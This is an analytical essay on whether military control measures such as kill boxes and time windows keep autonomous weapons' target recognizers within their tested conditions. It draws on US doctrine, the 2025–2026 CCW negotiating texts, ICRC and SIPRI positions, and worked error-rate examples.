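# Do kill boxes and time limits keep autonomous weapons within the conditions their target recognition was tested for?

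## Control measures and target recognizers

Once someone launches or activates an autonomous weapon, it finds and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. A commander's order limits where it may search and when it may fire. Within those limits, the weapon's software uses sensor data to decide which objects to attack and which to leave alone. Engineers measure how often the software makes mistakes, but only in the conditions they manage to test, such as certain backgrounds, vehicles and weather. Treaty drafts and military directives rely heavily on limits of area and time, so it matters whether those limits also keep the software within the conditions it was tested in.

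### Lines, areas and hours

A control measure is a boundary or time limit in a military order that sets who may fire, where and when. Armies used control measures long before autonomous weapons existed, because shells, aircraft and advancing troops share the same space. *JP 3-09*, the US military's joint manual on fire support, divides fire support measures into permissive ones, which speed up attacks, and restrictive ones, which protect friendly forces. The details below follow its 2019 edition unless another source is named.

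The fire support coordination line is permissive. A land or landing force commander draws it across the map ahead of the troops. Aircraft may not strike short of the line without coordinating with that commander. Beyond it, the air force can strike more freely, but ground and naval forces must coordinate before they fire. The commander places the line according to where the troops are, where they will go next and how far their guns reach, and moves it as they advance. A free-fire area is a separate measure, a region into which any weapon may fire without further coordination with the headquarters that set it up. The area beyond the line does not automatically become one. Usually only a division commander or someone more senior can create a free-fire area. Aircrews also use these areas to jettison bombs.

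A no-fire area prohibits both firing into the area and letting the effects of fire land there. A unit of any size may declare one. There are two exceptions: the headquarters that set up the area can approve a particular mission, and a unit attacked from inside the area may return fire with the minimum force needed to defend itself.

An engagement area is used in ground combat. *FM 1-02.1*, the US Army's dictionary of military terms, follows the Army's *Tactics* (2023) in defining it as an area where the commander concentrates effects "to contain and destroy an enemy force". The commander chooses the ground, and engineers may lay obstacles there to slow the attacker. The dictionary separately defines engagement criteria as the circumstances in which a unit opens fire, so a commander who has drawn the area still has to decide what will trigger fire.

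The kill box is the control measure that comes closest to the limits people now propose for autonomous weapons. It is a block of space with set boundaries on the ground and set altitudes. The commander of the supported component, such as the land forces, sets it up in consultation with everyone it affects. Aircraft, and in some boxes artillery, may then attack surface targets without consulting that commander again and without a controller directing each strike. Restrictions on the box also keep out uninvolved aircraft and friendly ground troops.

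Each of these fire-control areas and lines has an effective time as well as a place. On the specimen map in *JP 3-09*, one free-fire area runs for eight hours on 8 August, a neighbouring area with special restrictions on fire runs for two days, and a no-fire area has a start time but no end time. When a staff changes a measure, it announces the new time and checks that every liaison officer has passed it on, so that nobody fires using an outdated map. For an autonomous weapon, the time limit sets the period during which it may search and fire.

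### How the kill box developed

*Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) traces the kill box to the late 1970s, when planners in South Korea and West Germany laid a grid over the map to coordinate bombers, fighters, attack helicopters and artillery. The 1991 Gulf War made kill boxes familiar. *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) describes the squares used in that war as about 30 nautical miles long and slightly narrower, depending on latitude. (The paper gives "30 degree" grids, which must be a slip for 30 minutes of arc.) At Kuwait's latitude, each square covered roughly 2,700 square kilometres, a little more than Luxembourg.

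The squares served mainly to keep aircraft out of one another's way while they attacked Iraqi ground forces far from friendly troops. Finding targets was a separate job for "killer scouts", US Air Force crews who supplied target information to the aircraft assigned to a square.

In 2002 American air planners extended the kill box grid over the whole theatre and let users divide each square into nine "keypads" of about 10 nautical miles a side. A box was "open" when the land forces had agreed to keep their artillery fire below a set altitude. Since every square was now a kill box, crews began using kill boxes to describe any location, so an aircraft could be going to one just to refuel. After the invasion of Iraq, reviewers asked for a separate reference grid and a rule that aircraft go to a kill box only to attack.

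The first manual for all the services, published in June 2005, recorded these lessons and introduced two colours of kill box. A blue box permits attack from the air, while a purple box also permits artillery and other surface fire, usually with a minimum altitude for the aircraft and a maximum altitude for the shells.

A software problem led to the latest revision of the kill box manual. According to Fillman and DeFore, the US system for publishing air orders still used a 2004 message format that had no code for the new kind of kill box. The 2014 and 2018 editions of the manual gave instructions that systems in the field could not carry out, and the services noticed only in 2020. After a test in 2021, the working group recommended that every kill box appear on the airspace control order, the published list of who may use which airspace and when. The group reasoned that the "entire purpose"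 of a kill box is to represent coordination that the forces have already done. The new edition, the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), has restricted distribution, so outsiders cannot check what it adds on identifying targets.

Both published histories record forty years of argument about altitudes, artillery, grid references and message formats. Neither mentions a proposal to draw a box according to what a sensor can tell apart inside it. Consistent with this, NATO's fire support doctrine (2015) lists "surface kill boxes" among the means of controlling airspace and lists the no-fire area and the coordination line separately, among the measures for coordinating fire.

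### What still applies inside the box

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2006), an earlier edition of *JP 3-09*, gives the goal of a kill box as less coordination and more flexibility "while preventing fratricide", the killing of one's own side. Its paragraph on kill boxes ends there. The 2019 edition includes a warning in bold type that designating a kill box "is not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area". It also states that the law of war and the rules of engagement (a command's own rules on when its forces may shoot) apply inside the box. The manual gives the same warning for free-fire areas.

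*JP 3-09* also keeps the identification requirement in force, even when a target turns up unplanned and the crew has minutes to act. Someone has to establish what the target is from its characteristics, and someone has to confirm that it is a lawful target and still worth attacking.

Under the U.S. Air Force's *Counterland Operations* (2020), who checks a target before an attack depends on how close friendly troops are. Near friendly troops, the ground commander normally keeps the authority to release weapons and exercises it through a trained controller, who clears the aircraft to attack. Farther away, including inside a kill box, commanders may delegate that authority to the aircrew, who fire under the rules of engagement and the theatre's identification standards "without the need for additional clearance". Other aircraft or special forces may still point out targets to them.

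This arrangement removes the controller because the chance of hitting friendly troops is low, but the chance of hitting a bus may be no lower than before. Without the controller, telling a bus from a troop carrier depends more on the crew's own look before firing.

Control measures can hold some information about civilians. US staffs keep a no-strike list of protected places and a list of targets that they may attack only under restrictions. *JP 3-09* tells them to build control measures around the entries, such as a no-fire area around a hospital, and warns that failing to do so may kill civilians. These measures work for what the staff knows about when it draws the map, so they suit a hospital, which stays in place, much better than a convoy of refugees, which moves.

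Visibility helps shape boundaries in one case, the zones used for naval gunfire. *JP 3-09* says planners dividing a coast into these zones should consider whether observers can see them from the sea, because ships shoot faster and more accurately into ground they can observe. Planners can therefore draw areas around what a sensor needs, and have done so where the shooter's accuracy clearly depended on it. The published purpose of the kill box does not mention what a sensor needs.

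### How a recognizer decides

A recognizer is software that decides from sensor data whether an object belongs to a target class, such as armoured vehicles. The data may be a video frame, a heat image or a radar return. The software picks out patches that might be objects and scores each one on how closely it resembles the examples from which the software learned the class. If a score reaches a threshold, usually chosen by the designer, the recognizer reports a target. Otherwise the weapon keeps searching.

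A target recognizer can miss a target by scoring it too low, or raise a false alarm by scoring something else too high. If the weapon fires without human approval, a false alarm leads to a false engagement, which is an attack on an object that is not a lawful or intended target. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed targets, and lowering it does the opposite. No threshold eliminates both errors as long as some lorries score higher than some tanks.

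An invented example shows how the errors depend on conditions. Suppose the recognizer's scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for civilian lorries and another centred on 4 for tanks, each with a standard deviation of 1, and it classifies anything scoring above 2.5 as a tank. It then misses about 7 tanks in 100 and mistakes about 6 lorries in 1,000 for tanks, or on average about two in 300.

Suppose the same weapon is used somewhere with a different background, or where lorries carry bulkier loads, and this raises the lorries' scores by 1. The threshold and the tanks' scores are unchanged, but the false alarm rate rises to 67 in 1,000, so the recognizer picks twenty of the 300 lorries. Its output doesn't reveal the change, because each of the twenty scores above 2.5, just as a tank would.

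A test therefore estimates a conditional probability. For false alarms it is P(s ≥ t | lorry, c), where s is the score, t the threshold and c the conditions of the test. Without c, the number has no definite meaning. A validity condition is any circumstance under which the testers measured the error rates and to which those rates apply, such as the background, the visibility, the angle of view or the kinds of vehicle in the scene. Together, these conditions make up the validity envelope. A recognizer may still work well outside its envelope, but nobody has measured whether it does, so a commander can no longer use the figure in the test report to estimate the risk. Experiments are needed to determine how much error rates change with the background or the viewing angle.

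Testers may also report false alarms per square kilometre searched instead of per object. That rate depends on the clutter at the test site, meaning everything in the scene that is not a target but returns a signal to the sensor. If the rate were one false alarm per 100 square kilometres, again an invented figure, a full search of a Gulf War grid square would produce about 27 false alarms, and a search of one keypad about three. A smaller box gives the recognizer fewer chances to be wrong. But the rate carries over only if the ground in the box is about as cluttered as the ground at the test site, and shrinking the box does not ensure that.

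### From the pilot to the recognizer

A target recognizer could fit within existing US doctrine. *JP 3-09* lists acceptable means of positive identification, including visual recognition and techniques that recognize a target from its physical characteristics without the target's cooperation. It adds that accuracy is a property of the method and "should remain a constant", whereas a commander may change the criteria for characterizing a contact as friend, enemy or neutral. This makes sense as a rule about authority, because no commander can order a sensor to be more accurate, but a sensor's accuracy can change with conditions. The same chapter notes that neighbouring objects can lose their contrast in a thermal image around dusk and dawn, and it advises caution about relying on thermal imaging alone.

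A pilot using that heat image can notice that it has gone flat and fly round for another look, ask someone, or return without dropping the bombs. Pilots still misidentify targets, which the U.S. Air Force lists among the causes of friendly fire and civilian deaths. But because a crew observes the conditions along with the target, the people who drew kill boxes could leave the conditions out. A recognizer with a fixed threshold scores whatever image the sensor delivers, flat or sharp, unless its designers have added a check on the image itself.

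If such a recognizer replaces the crew, the order can keep the same grid reference, altitudes and hours. If everyone obeys it, friendly troops are still outside the box, friendly aircraft and shells are still kept apart, and the weapon has no permission to fire after the window closes. Those assurances were the reason for drawing the box, and they do not depend on who or what identifies the targets. But the box never ensured that the ground, traffic and air inside it would resemble a test range. The remaining question is what it still guarantees about the recognizer's errors when nobody looks before the weapon fires.

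## What treaty drafts and military directives expect of area and time limits

The main proposals for regulating autonomous weapons all limit where the weapon may operate and for how long. Drafters want these limits for different reasons, and often mix those reasons in a single sentence. A limit can let a commander judge a specific attack before launching it, cap the harm the weapon does if something goes wrong, or keep the weapon in places where its recognizer works reliably. A limit that serves either of the first two purposes well may still do nothing to keep the recognizer's error rates near their tested values.

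### Three jobs for one boundary

In a hypothetical order, a commander sends up a weapon carrying four munitions to hunt tanks for two hours in one keypad of the kill box grid.

The law of war requires the commander to decide whether the targets of this attack are military objectives, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and whether feasible precautions could reduce that harm. Nobody could decide this for a weapon free to roam a whole country for a month. If the attack is limited to one keypad and two hours, the staff can establish that the area contains a village in one corner, a main road and a reported tank company, and the commander can weigh them. The commander can rely on that assessment only if what the staff found stays true until the two hours are over.

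The same order also limits the harm. The weapon can strike at most four times, inside about 343 square kilometres, within the two hours. These limits depend on the weapon's navigation, clock and number of munitions, and hardly at all on the recognizer. Let λ be the number of false alarms per square kilometre, A the area that the weapon searches once, and N the number of engagements it may carry out. The expected number of false engagements cannot exceed the smaller of λA and N. At the hypothetical rate used earlier, one false alarm per 100 square kilometres, λA is about 3.4. If unfamiliar ground multiplies the rate by ten, λA rises to 34, but N is still four. A commander can know N without knowing λ. All four strikes could still hit buses, however, and the probability of that cannot be worked out from the cap.

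Keeping the recognizer reliable is harder, because λ stays near its tested value only if conditions in the keypad stay within the validity envelope for the whole two hours. The commander relies on that value too, because weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires some idea of how often the weapon will hit a bus. If the tested value does not apply in the keypad, the commander has in effect approved a different attack from the one that takes place.

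### The Geneva draft of December 2025

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. In 2023 its parties asked their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept the evolving wording in one document, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The 18 December version covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks.

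Paragraph 7 of section III lists measures by which states "should" ensure human judgement and control. Under measure 7B, states should make sure that the weapon's effects "can be adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use", partly by limiting the types of targets, the duration and geographical scope of the operation, and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake autonomously.

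The word "anticipated" means that a person has to foresee what this operation will do, so limits on area and time serve to support a commander's judgement. The word "controlled" means that these limits, together with the number of engagements, also serve to cap harm. The list does not include the background, the visibility or the presence of civilians. The draft introduces the limits with "including by", so they are only examples of how to meet the requirement, and it gives no figures for them.

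A lawyer could still argue that 7B requires reliability, because nobody can adequately anticipate the effects of a weapon whose error rate is unknown in the place where it will operate. That seems a fair reading, but it makes 7B harder to satisfy, because a state would have to show both that the area is bounded and that the recognizer works inside it.

Measure 7E calls for states to limit the weapon to a "defined perimeter" and restrict its use to "military objects", to minimize the likelihood of harm to civilians. A perimeter makes that harm less likely only if it encloses an area where civilians are few or where the weapon can tell them apart from its targets, and 7E requires neither. A perimeter around a market town on market day would satisfy the perimeter requirement. The measure also omits duration, which appears only in 7B.

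Other parts of the GGE on LAWS draft do address the circumstances of use. Section III, paragraph 2, would ban the use of weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires "in the circumstances of their use". Section IV, paragraph 4, asks states to use testing, including realistic simulations, and training to make sure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations in its expected use, and its likely effects in different circumstances.

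The draft therefore contains most of what it needs to keep a recognizer within its tested conditions, but no provision requires the area and time window that commanders set under section III to match the conditions that engineers test under section IV. Under measure 7C, a weapon could not significantly change its mission parameters, including the size of its box, without human intervention.

### What survived until September

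UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists four later versions: a rolling text of June 2026, a draft report circulated on 7 July, a revision of 3 September and the final report. The changes to the limits appear in all four.

The July draft no longer contained the restriction to military objects. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regrets the loss and proposes restoring the restriction. The paper also refers to the control measures as (a) to (d), whereas the December draft had five, A to E. This suggests that all of 7E was removed, including the perimeter, although the drafters may have moved part of it elsewhere.

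The July draft also added a requirement, in paragraph 39, that the functions by which a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets be adequately predictable and reliable. Its provisions on testing now mentioned "realistic and variable operational environments". This was the closest the Geneva texts came to requiring that a weapon work properly in the conditions where a commander uses it.

According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the 3 September session, the chair told delegates that one of the control measures in the revised draft was essentially the language of the group's 2023 report with some clarification added. In that report, as summarized in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the group told states to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of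 operations. So the core of 7B was very probably still in the draft a day before adoption.

The chair also acknowledged that some delegations disputed the terms used in paragraph 39, which they said were not agreed terms in the law of war and had no shared interpretation. He kept the terms and added wording to explain what they meant in this context.

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation, describes nearly 15 hours of closed-door revisions to the draft on the final day. US and Russian diplomats had the words "predictable" and "reliable" removed, along with a provision on ethical considerations and one under which people would have reviewed military targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch, which IANS also cites, reported that references to explainability and traceability were also removed.

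The group adopted the report by consensus. The chair dates the adoption to Friday 4 September, the last scheduled day. Delegates stopped the clock that evening to finish, and *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP dispatch carried by Geo News, reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on the Saturday.

None of these accounts lists the limits on duration and area among the deletions. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, the chair presented the result a week later and listed a requirement of human judgement and control, a specification of how people exercise it, and "relevant measures". The limits in 7B therefore probably survived in some form, but 7E's perimeter probably did not. The accounts do not show whether the final report still lists duration, geographical scope and number of engagements separately.

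The loss of "predictable" and "reliable" matters more here than the exact phrasing of the limits. Area and time limits can still help a commander foresee and restrict the effects of an attack, but the report no longer contains its plainest demand that the targeting functions work dependably. It keeps a weaker requirement, which the chair described as ensuring that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. A government could base a duty to check test conditions on that requirement, but it would have to argue for it. Removing the human review of targets makes the problem worse, because a reviewer might have noticed that the recognizer had mistakenly selected a bus.

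Before the report was adopted, the chair recorded how the group understood its definition of autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations transcript for 4 September. A "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. The report therefore covers a system ordered to hit any tank in a kill box, however small the box is.

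Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that the report did not reflect all the progress made but gave states enough to begin negotiating a treaty. The CCW's Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without starting those negotiations because Russia refused the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

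### The area and what is in it

In its May 2021 position, the Red Cross notes that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. For the rest, it recommends a combination of limits, including limits on duration, geographical scope and scale. One stated reason for these limits is to enable human judgement and control over a specific attack.

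A separate item in the Red Cross's 2021 position limits the situations in which armed forces may use such weapons, for example to those where civilians and civilian objects are absent. The Red Cross needs this second limit because an area limit alone does not keep civilians out of the weapon's path. Two areas of sea may be the same size and have the same time limit, but one of them may be full of fishing boats.

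In August 2026 the ICRC asked for two additions to the Geneva draft: a ban on weapons triggered by the presence of people, and a rule limiting targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. It did not then ask for a paragraph confining the weapons to situations without civilians, though it said a treaty would need further elements and referred to a December 2025 position paper.

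Target types are restricted because some objects can stop being lawful targets before the weapon finds them. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon finds it. A tank remains a military object for the whole window, so the commander's judgement about it goes out of date much more slowly. Limiting target types therefore reduces the damage a longer window can do, but only if the recognizer can still tell a tank from a bus.

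The ICRC also argued that two rules together put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practice. One banned weapons with effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and the other required predictability and reliability. It called the provisions on testing and reliability essential to meaningful human control. On this view, a commander cannot exercise the judgement that area and time limits are supposed to support unless the weapon behaves predictably within them. The final report kept one of the two rules in some form but dropped the wording of the other.

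A similar separation runs through *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), which Boulanin, Davison, Goussac and Peldán Carlsson wrote for the Red Cross and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They sort the ways of controlling an autonomous weapon into three groups:

- controls on how the weapon operates, including the type of target, the time and space in which it operates, its effects and its means of deactivation
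- controls on the environment, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out for the duration
- controls through interaction between people and the machine, such as supervising it and intervening when necessary

Area and time belong to the first group and the absence of civilians to the second. A commander can set a boundary by entering coordinates, but controlling the environment requires either people and equipment on the ground, such as fences, warnings and patrols, or choosing an empty area such as desert. The 2020 report recommends combining these measures according to the situation, so a commander who sets a small kill box must still consider who is inside it.

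In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (SIPRI, 2021), Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac argue that people who use an autonomous weapon can comply with the law only if they can foresee its effects reliably enough to know whether they would break the law, run its operation in line with the rules on attacks, and trace what it did back to human beings. Area and time limits help most with running the operation. They also help with foreseeing effects, since less can happen in a small area, but reliable foresight also requires evidence about how the weapon behaves in the circumstances at hand.

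The Red Cross and SIPRI documents analyze law and military practice. They can support the claim that the limits serve different purposes, but they do not measure how recognition errors change as an area grows or a time window lengthens, so they cannot show how well a given kill box keeps target recognition reliable.

### The Pentagon's environmental constraints

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, limits engagements by environmental conditions as well as by area and time. The original 2012 edition required only that weapons complete engagements within a timeframe consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. The January 2023 edition added a geographic area and other relevant environmental and operational constraints. A weapon that cannot stay within these limits must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator.

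The directive therefore addresses reliability more clearly than the Geneva drafts do, and other provisions reinforce this. It requires testing to give sufficient confidence that the weapon will function as anticipated in realistic environments, against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. An approved weapon may need a new senior review if developers modify it so that its intended environments, its targets or the expected countermeasures differ substantially from those approved.

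However, the directive's rules do not fully determine what a particular order must contain. They require the constraints to match what the commander and operator intend, and a commander may intend to use the weapon over ground where nobody has tested it. The directive does not say which environmental constraints are relevant, or that the order for each mission must state them. The rule about ending an engagement also assumes that the weapon can detect when it has left its limits. A clock and a navigation receiver are enough to detect that the time window has closed or that the edge of the box is near, but not that the background has changed or the haze has thickened. A weapon with no means of detecting those changes will not stop because of them.

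The Pentagon is revising the directive after President Trump ordered an update in June 2026. IANS reported that the department had not released it by late September. People still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions. If the new edition kept the timeframe and the area but dropped the phrase about environmental constraints, a commander could draw the same kill box as before, but the directive would no longer explicitly require the weapon to stay within environmental limits inside it.

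### Leaving the form of control to states

In the United Nations transcript of the September preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate calls human control of autonomous weapons an important element in complying with the law of war, but says that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. In Russia's view, existing international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and nobody has given a convincing reason for additional preventive restrictions or bans. Russia also holds that these weapons have large advantages that can reduce the harm done in war.

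Türkiye stated a related position on the day the report was adopted, according to the United Nations transcript. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations, that its references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing law, and that they do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also read the rule on mission parameters as allowing a weapon to act autonomously, including to navigate and protect itself, within parameters that a person has authorized beforehand. On this reading, authorizing the area and time window may be the last decision a person makes, so those limits matter a great deal.

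The United States framed its concerns more narrowly. Its delegate told the United Nations session of 3 September that the remaining work was largely technical. He said the text had to state any legal principles accurately and clearly separate them from recommendations. He also pointed out that states belong to different treaties and hold different views of the law.

A practical argument also supports letting each state set its own limits. A gun defending a warship in the open ocean and a weapon loitering near a town need very different limits, so a treaty that fixed the permitted area in square kilometres would be too strict for one and too loose for the other. A government that knows its own sensors can also set a better limit than a diplomatic conference can. Much of what it knows about where its target recognition fails is likely to be secret, and it will not want the wording of an international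 rule to reveal this to an enemy.

Austria's delegate raised the main objection at the same preparatory meeting, warning that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the application of international law, according to the United Nations transcript. With area and time limits, for example, two states could both report that they limit duration and geographical scope, but their reports would not show that one had tested its weapon on the kind of ground inside the box and the other only on a desert range.

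There is a strong argument for letting states decide how many kilometres or hours to allow, but a weaker one for letting them decide what those limits should achieve. An instrument could let each state set its own limits and keep its test data secret, while still requiring it to establish before each use that its tests covered the conditions the weapon is likely to meet within those limits.

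## When an area and a time window can stand in for a tested condition

A commander who treats a kill box and a window as evidence that the test results still apply is relying on an argument, even if nobody writes it down. It has four premises:

1. The recognizer makes acceptably few errors under conditions C, the ones in which engineers tested it.
2. The commander can choose an area and a window in which C holds.
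3. C keeps holding until the window closes.
4. The weapon stays inside the area and stops on time.

If all four are true, the recognizer will make acceptably few errors throughout the attack. The commander uses the area and the window, which are easy to specify, in place of the conditions that matter.

The British campaign group Article 36 makes a similar argument in its discussion paper *Target profiles* (2019). A target profile is the pattern of sensor data that triggers a weapon, and anyone who relies on one makes assumptions about what will match it. The group wants people to limit where, when and for how long a weapon searches so that these assumptions "can be reasonably expected to remain valid". These limits do not by themselves give a commander adequate information about what lies within them, the group adds, so someone still has to gather it.

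### Where the argument can fail

A single error rate averages over whatever mix of conditions the testers happened to use, so a recognizer can have a good average and still fail badly in one kind of place. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* that ordinary accuracy testing treats the test images as a fair sample of the images the software will process in use. They add that this may be false, because developers normally collect balanced data so that the software does well on every category.

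Testers can measure how often a system fails in each condition separately. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, do this for safety-relevant software such as the object detectors in self-driving cars. They divide the world into situations and estimate a failure rate for each. For example, rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night combine to make eight situations. When they tried this on a detector that finds people in road scenes, they found situations where it performed poorly and gaps in the data that a single overall rate had hidden.

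Measuring a separate error rate for each situation takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that a recognizer mistakes fewer than 0.5% of civilian vehicles for tanks, testers need about 600 vehicles in a row without a mistake. Testing eight situations to that standard takes about 4,800 vehicles. Ten yes-or-no conditions combine into 1,024 situations, which take more than 600,000 vehicles. Herd and colleagues also have to assume that the failure rate is roughly steady within each situation, and their list leaves out any situation that nobody has thought of. The premise about tested reliability can still be true of the situations on the list, so a commander who relies on it has to keep the weapon within them.

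That means judging from a map, some photographs and a few reports whether a new place belongs on the list. Insurers of driverless cars face a similar problem. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimates crash rates for hypothetical launches in new cities using data from the most similar cities where the cars already drive. For Denver, which it matches mainly with Austin and Phoenix, the estimate is 0.98 crashes per million miles, but the 95% interval runs from 0.20 to 3.94. The interval is narrower when the new city more closely resembles the existing ones or the cars have driven more miles in them.

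Unlike the insurer, a commander can keep the weapon off unfamiliar ground or send a drone to look first. How much this helps depends on where the enemy has put its tanks.

Even when conditions in the area match those tested, the match may not last. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* that the conditions that justified launching a loitering weapon, which circles in search of targets, can change rapidly in war. Boulanin and colleagues, in their 2020 report, tie the lawfulness of an attack to the "continuing validity" of the user's assumptions about the target and its surroundings.

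A shorter window leaves less time for conditions to change, and for some conditions that is enough. The rock under a kill box, for example, will be the same two hours later. But the period that matters starts at the last look, the most recent observation of the area before the weapon acts there alone. If a drone photographs the box at noon, and the weapon arrives at one o'clock and searches until three, the conditions have to hold for three hours, even though the order gives a two-hour window.

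The premise that the weapon stays inside its limits is the easiest to defend. A fault or a jammed navigation signal could take it outside the box, but designers can prepare for this. Boulanin and colleagues describe functions that make a weapon stop, destroy itself or return to a set area when it leaves its limits of space or time. These functions don't affect whether the tested condition holds inside the box.

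### The error rate in a box

Most boxes contain several conditions at once. Call each occasion on which the recognizer scores an object that is not a target an encounter. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the false alarm rates per encounter under conditions 1, 2 and so on, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be the shares of encounters that happen under each. The false alarm rate in the box is then

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

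Zhao and colleagues use the same weighted sum for image classifiers and call the weights the operational profile. With the numbers of encounters n₁, n₂ and so on in place of the shares, the expected number of false alarms is

F = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …

For a weapon that fires without human approval and has enough munitions, F is also the expected number of false engagements.

When the mix of conditions changes, the overall failure rate can rise even if the recognizer performs exactly as before under each condition. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots and similar machines, gives an example with four scenarios in which a machine succeeds 98%, 95%, 86% and 94% of the time. At first the scenarios make up 60%, 20%, 5% and 15% of its work, and it fails 3.8% of the time overall. If the shares change to 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%, it fails 5.75% of the time, about 50% more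 often, because it meets the hardest scenario more often. According to the paper, a monitor that checks only the sensor data may miss such a shift.

Engineers have long applied this reasoning to munitions. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, calculates false attacks per square kilometre by multiplying the density of objects the munition could mistake for targets by the chance that it attacks one it encounters, then adding the results for all types of object. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, include time by modelling the expected number of encounters as the density of these objects multiplied by the width of the strip the sensor covers, the munition's speed and the duration of the search.

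A weapon that scans a strip 500 metres wide at 200 kilometres per hour covers 100 square kilometres in an hour. In a two-hour window it could search a box of that size twice, encountering some vehicles again and others that have since arrived. The repeat encounters may add fewer errors than the formula suggests. Jacques expects munitions that follow the same path in the same direction to respond similarly to the same object, so if one correctly ignores a vehicle, the next is likely to ignore it too.

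An order that sets an area and a time window determines where and for how long encounters can happen, but not how many there will be or under what conditions.

### Four tests for a good proxy

A box can stand in for a condition if knowing the box is enough to know which error rate applies. That is so when the condition passes four tests:

- It is uniform across the area, so the sum has only one term.
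- It lasts from the last look until the window closes, so the same term applies throughout.
- The commander can check it beforehand, and so knows which term it is.
- It does not change because someone drew the box.

A kill box needs to be uniform only where the recognizer encounters objects, and only in features that affect the recognizer's errors. If a lorry's colour doesn't affect a heat sensor, the box can contain lorries of every colour. More boxes are acceptable for a better recognizer, because fewer differences affect its errors.

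Checking is harder than the munition models assume. Kish and colleagues expect planners to get every parameter from the sensor's specification and from intelligence on the enemy's order of battle (its units and equipment), which includes tank companies but not civilian vehicles such as farm lorries.

In their example, a munition that can attack only once searches for one target among an expected 25 false targets, objects that it might mistake for the real thing. If planners cap the chance of a false attack at 20%, the munition reports 56% of the real targets it meets when using the best constant threshold. If there are actually 50 false targets and the threshold stays the same, the chance of a false attack rises to about 35% by the same formula.

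Drawing the box should not change the condition, and this requirement covers changes caused by reactions to the attack. Soil and rock do not react, but an enemy who works out where the boxes are can put decoys in them, and civilians who expect fighting may leave one place and crowd into another.

Boulanin and colleagues judge a place by how predictable and observable it is, how far the user can control it, and whether an enemy can interfere. They use these characteristics, which overlap with the tests here, to decide how much human control an attack needs. Uniformity is not one of the characteristics, but it needs a separate test here because a boundary on a map makes everything inside it look alike.

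If a condition fails a test, the boundary gives no assurance about that condition, and the commander needs other evidence, such as a live picture of the area. The weapon may still be accurate in that condition.

### A village inside the box

A hypothetical kill box covers 100 square kilometres, 95% of it open ground and 5% a village. It holds 200 civilian vehicles, 20 in the open and 180 in the village. In tests, the recognizer misclassified 0.5% of civilian vehicles as tanks on open ground and 5% in villages. The example assumes that the weapon meets each vehicle once.

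A staff officer who weights the two rates by area gets 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.725%, or about 1.5 false engagements among 200 vehicles. The correct calculation weights the rates by the number of vehicles and gives 20 × 0.5% + 180 × 5% = 9.1 false engagements. That is about six times the staff officer's figure, and 9 of the 9.1 are expected in the village.

The difference could easily change the commander's decision. Suppose that the box also holds ten tanks and that the recognizer finds nine of them. Weighting by area gives an estimate of about one false engagement in seven, but half would be false. If the weapon carries four munitions and meets the tanks and civilian vehicles in random order, on average two of its strikes will hit civilian vehicles.

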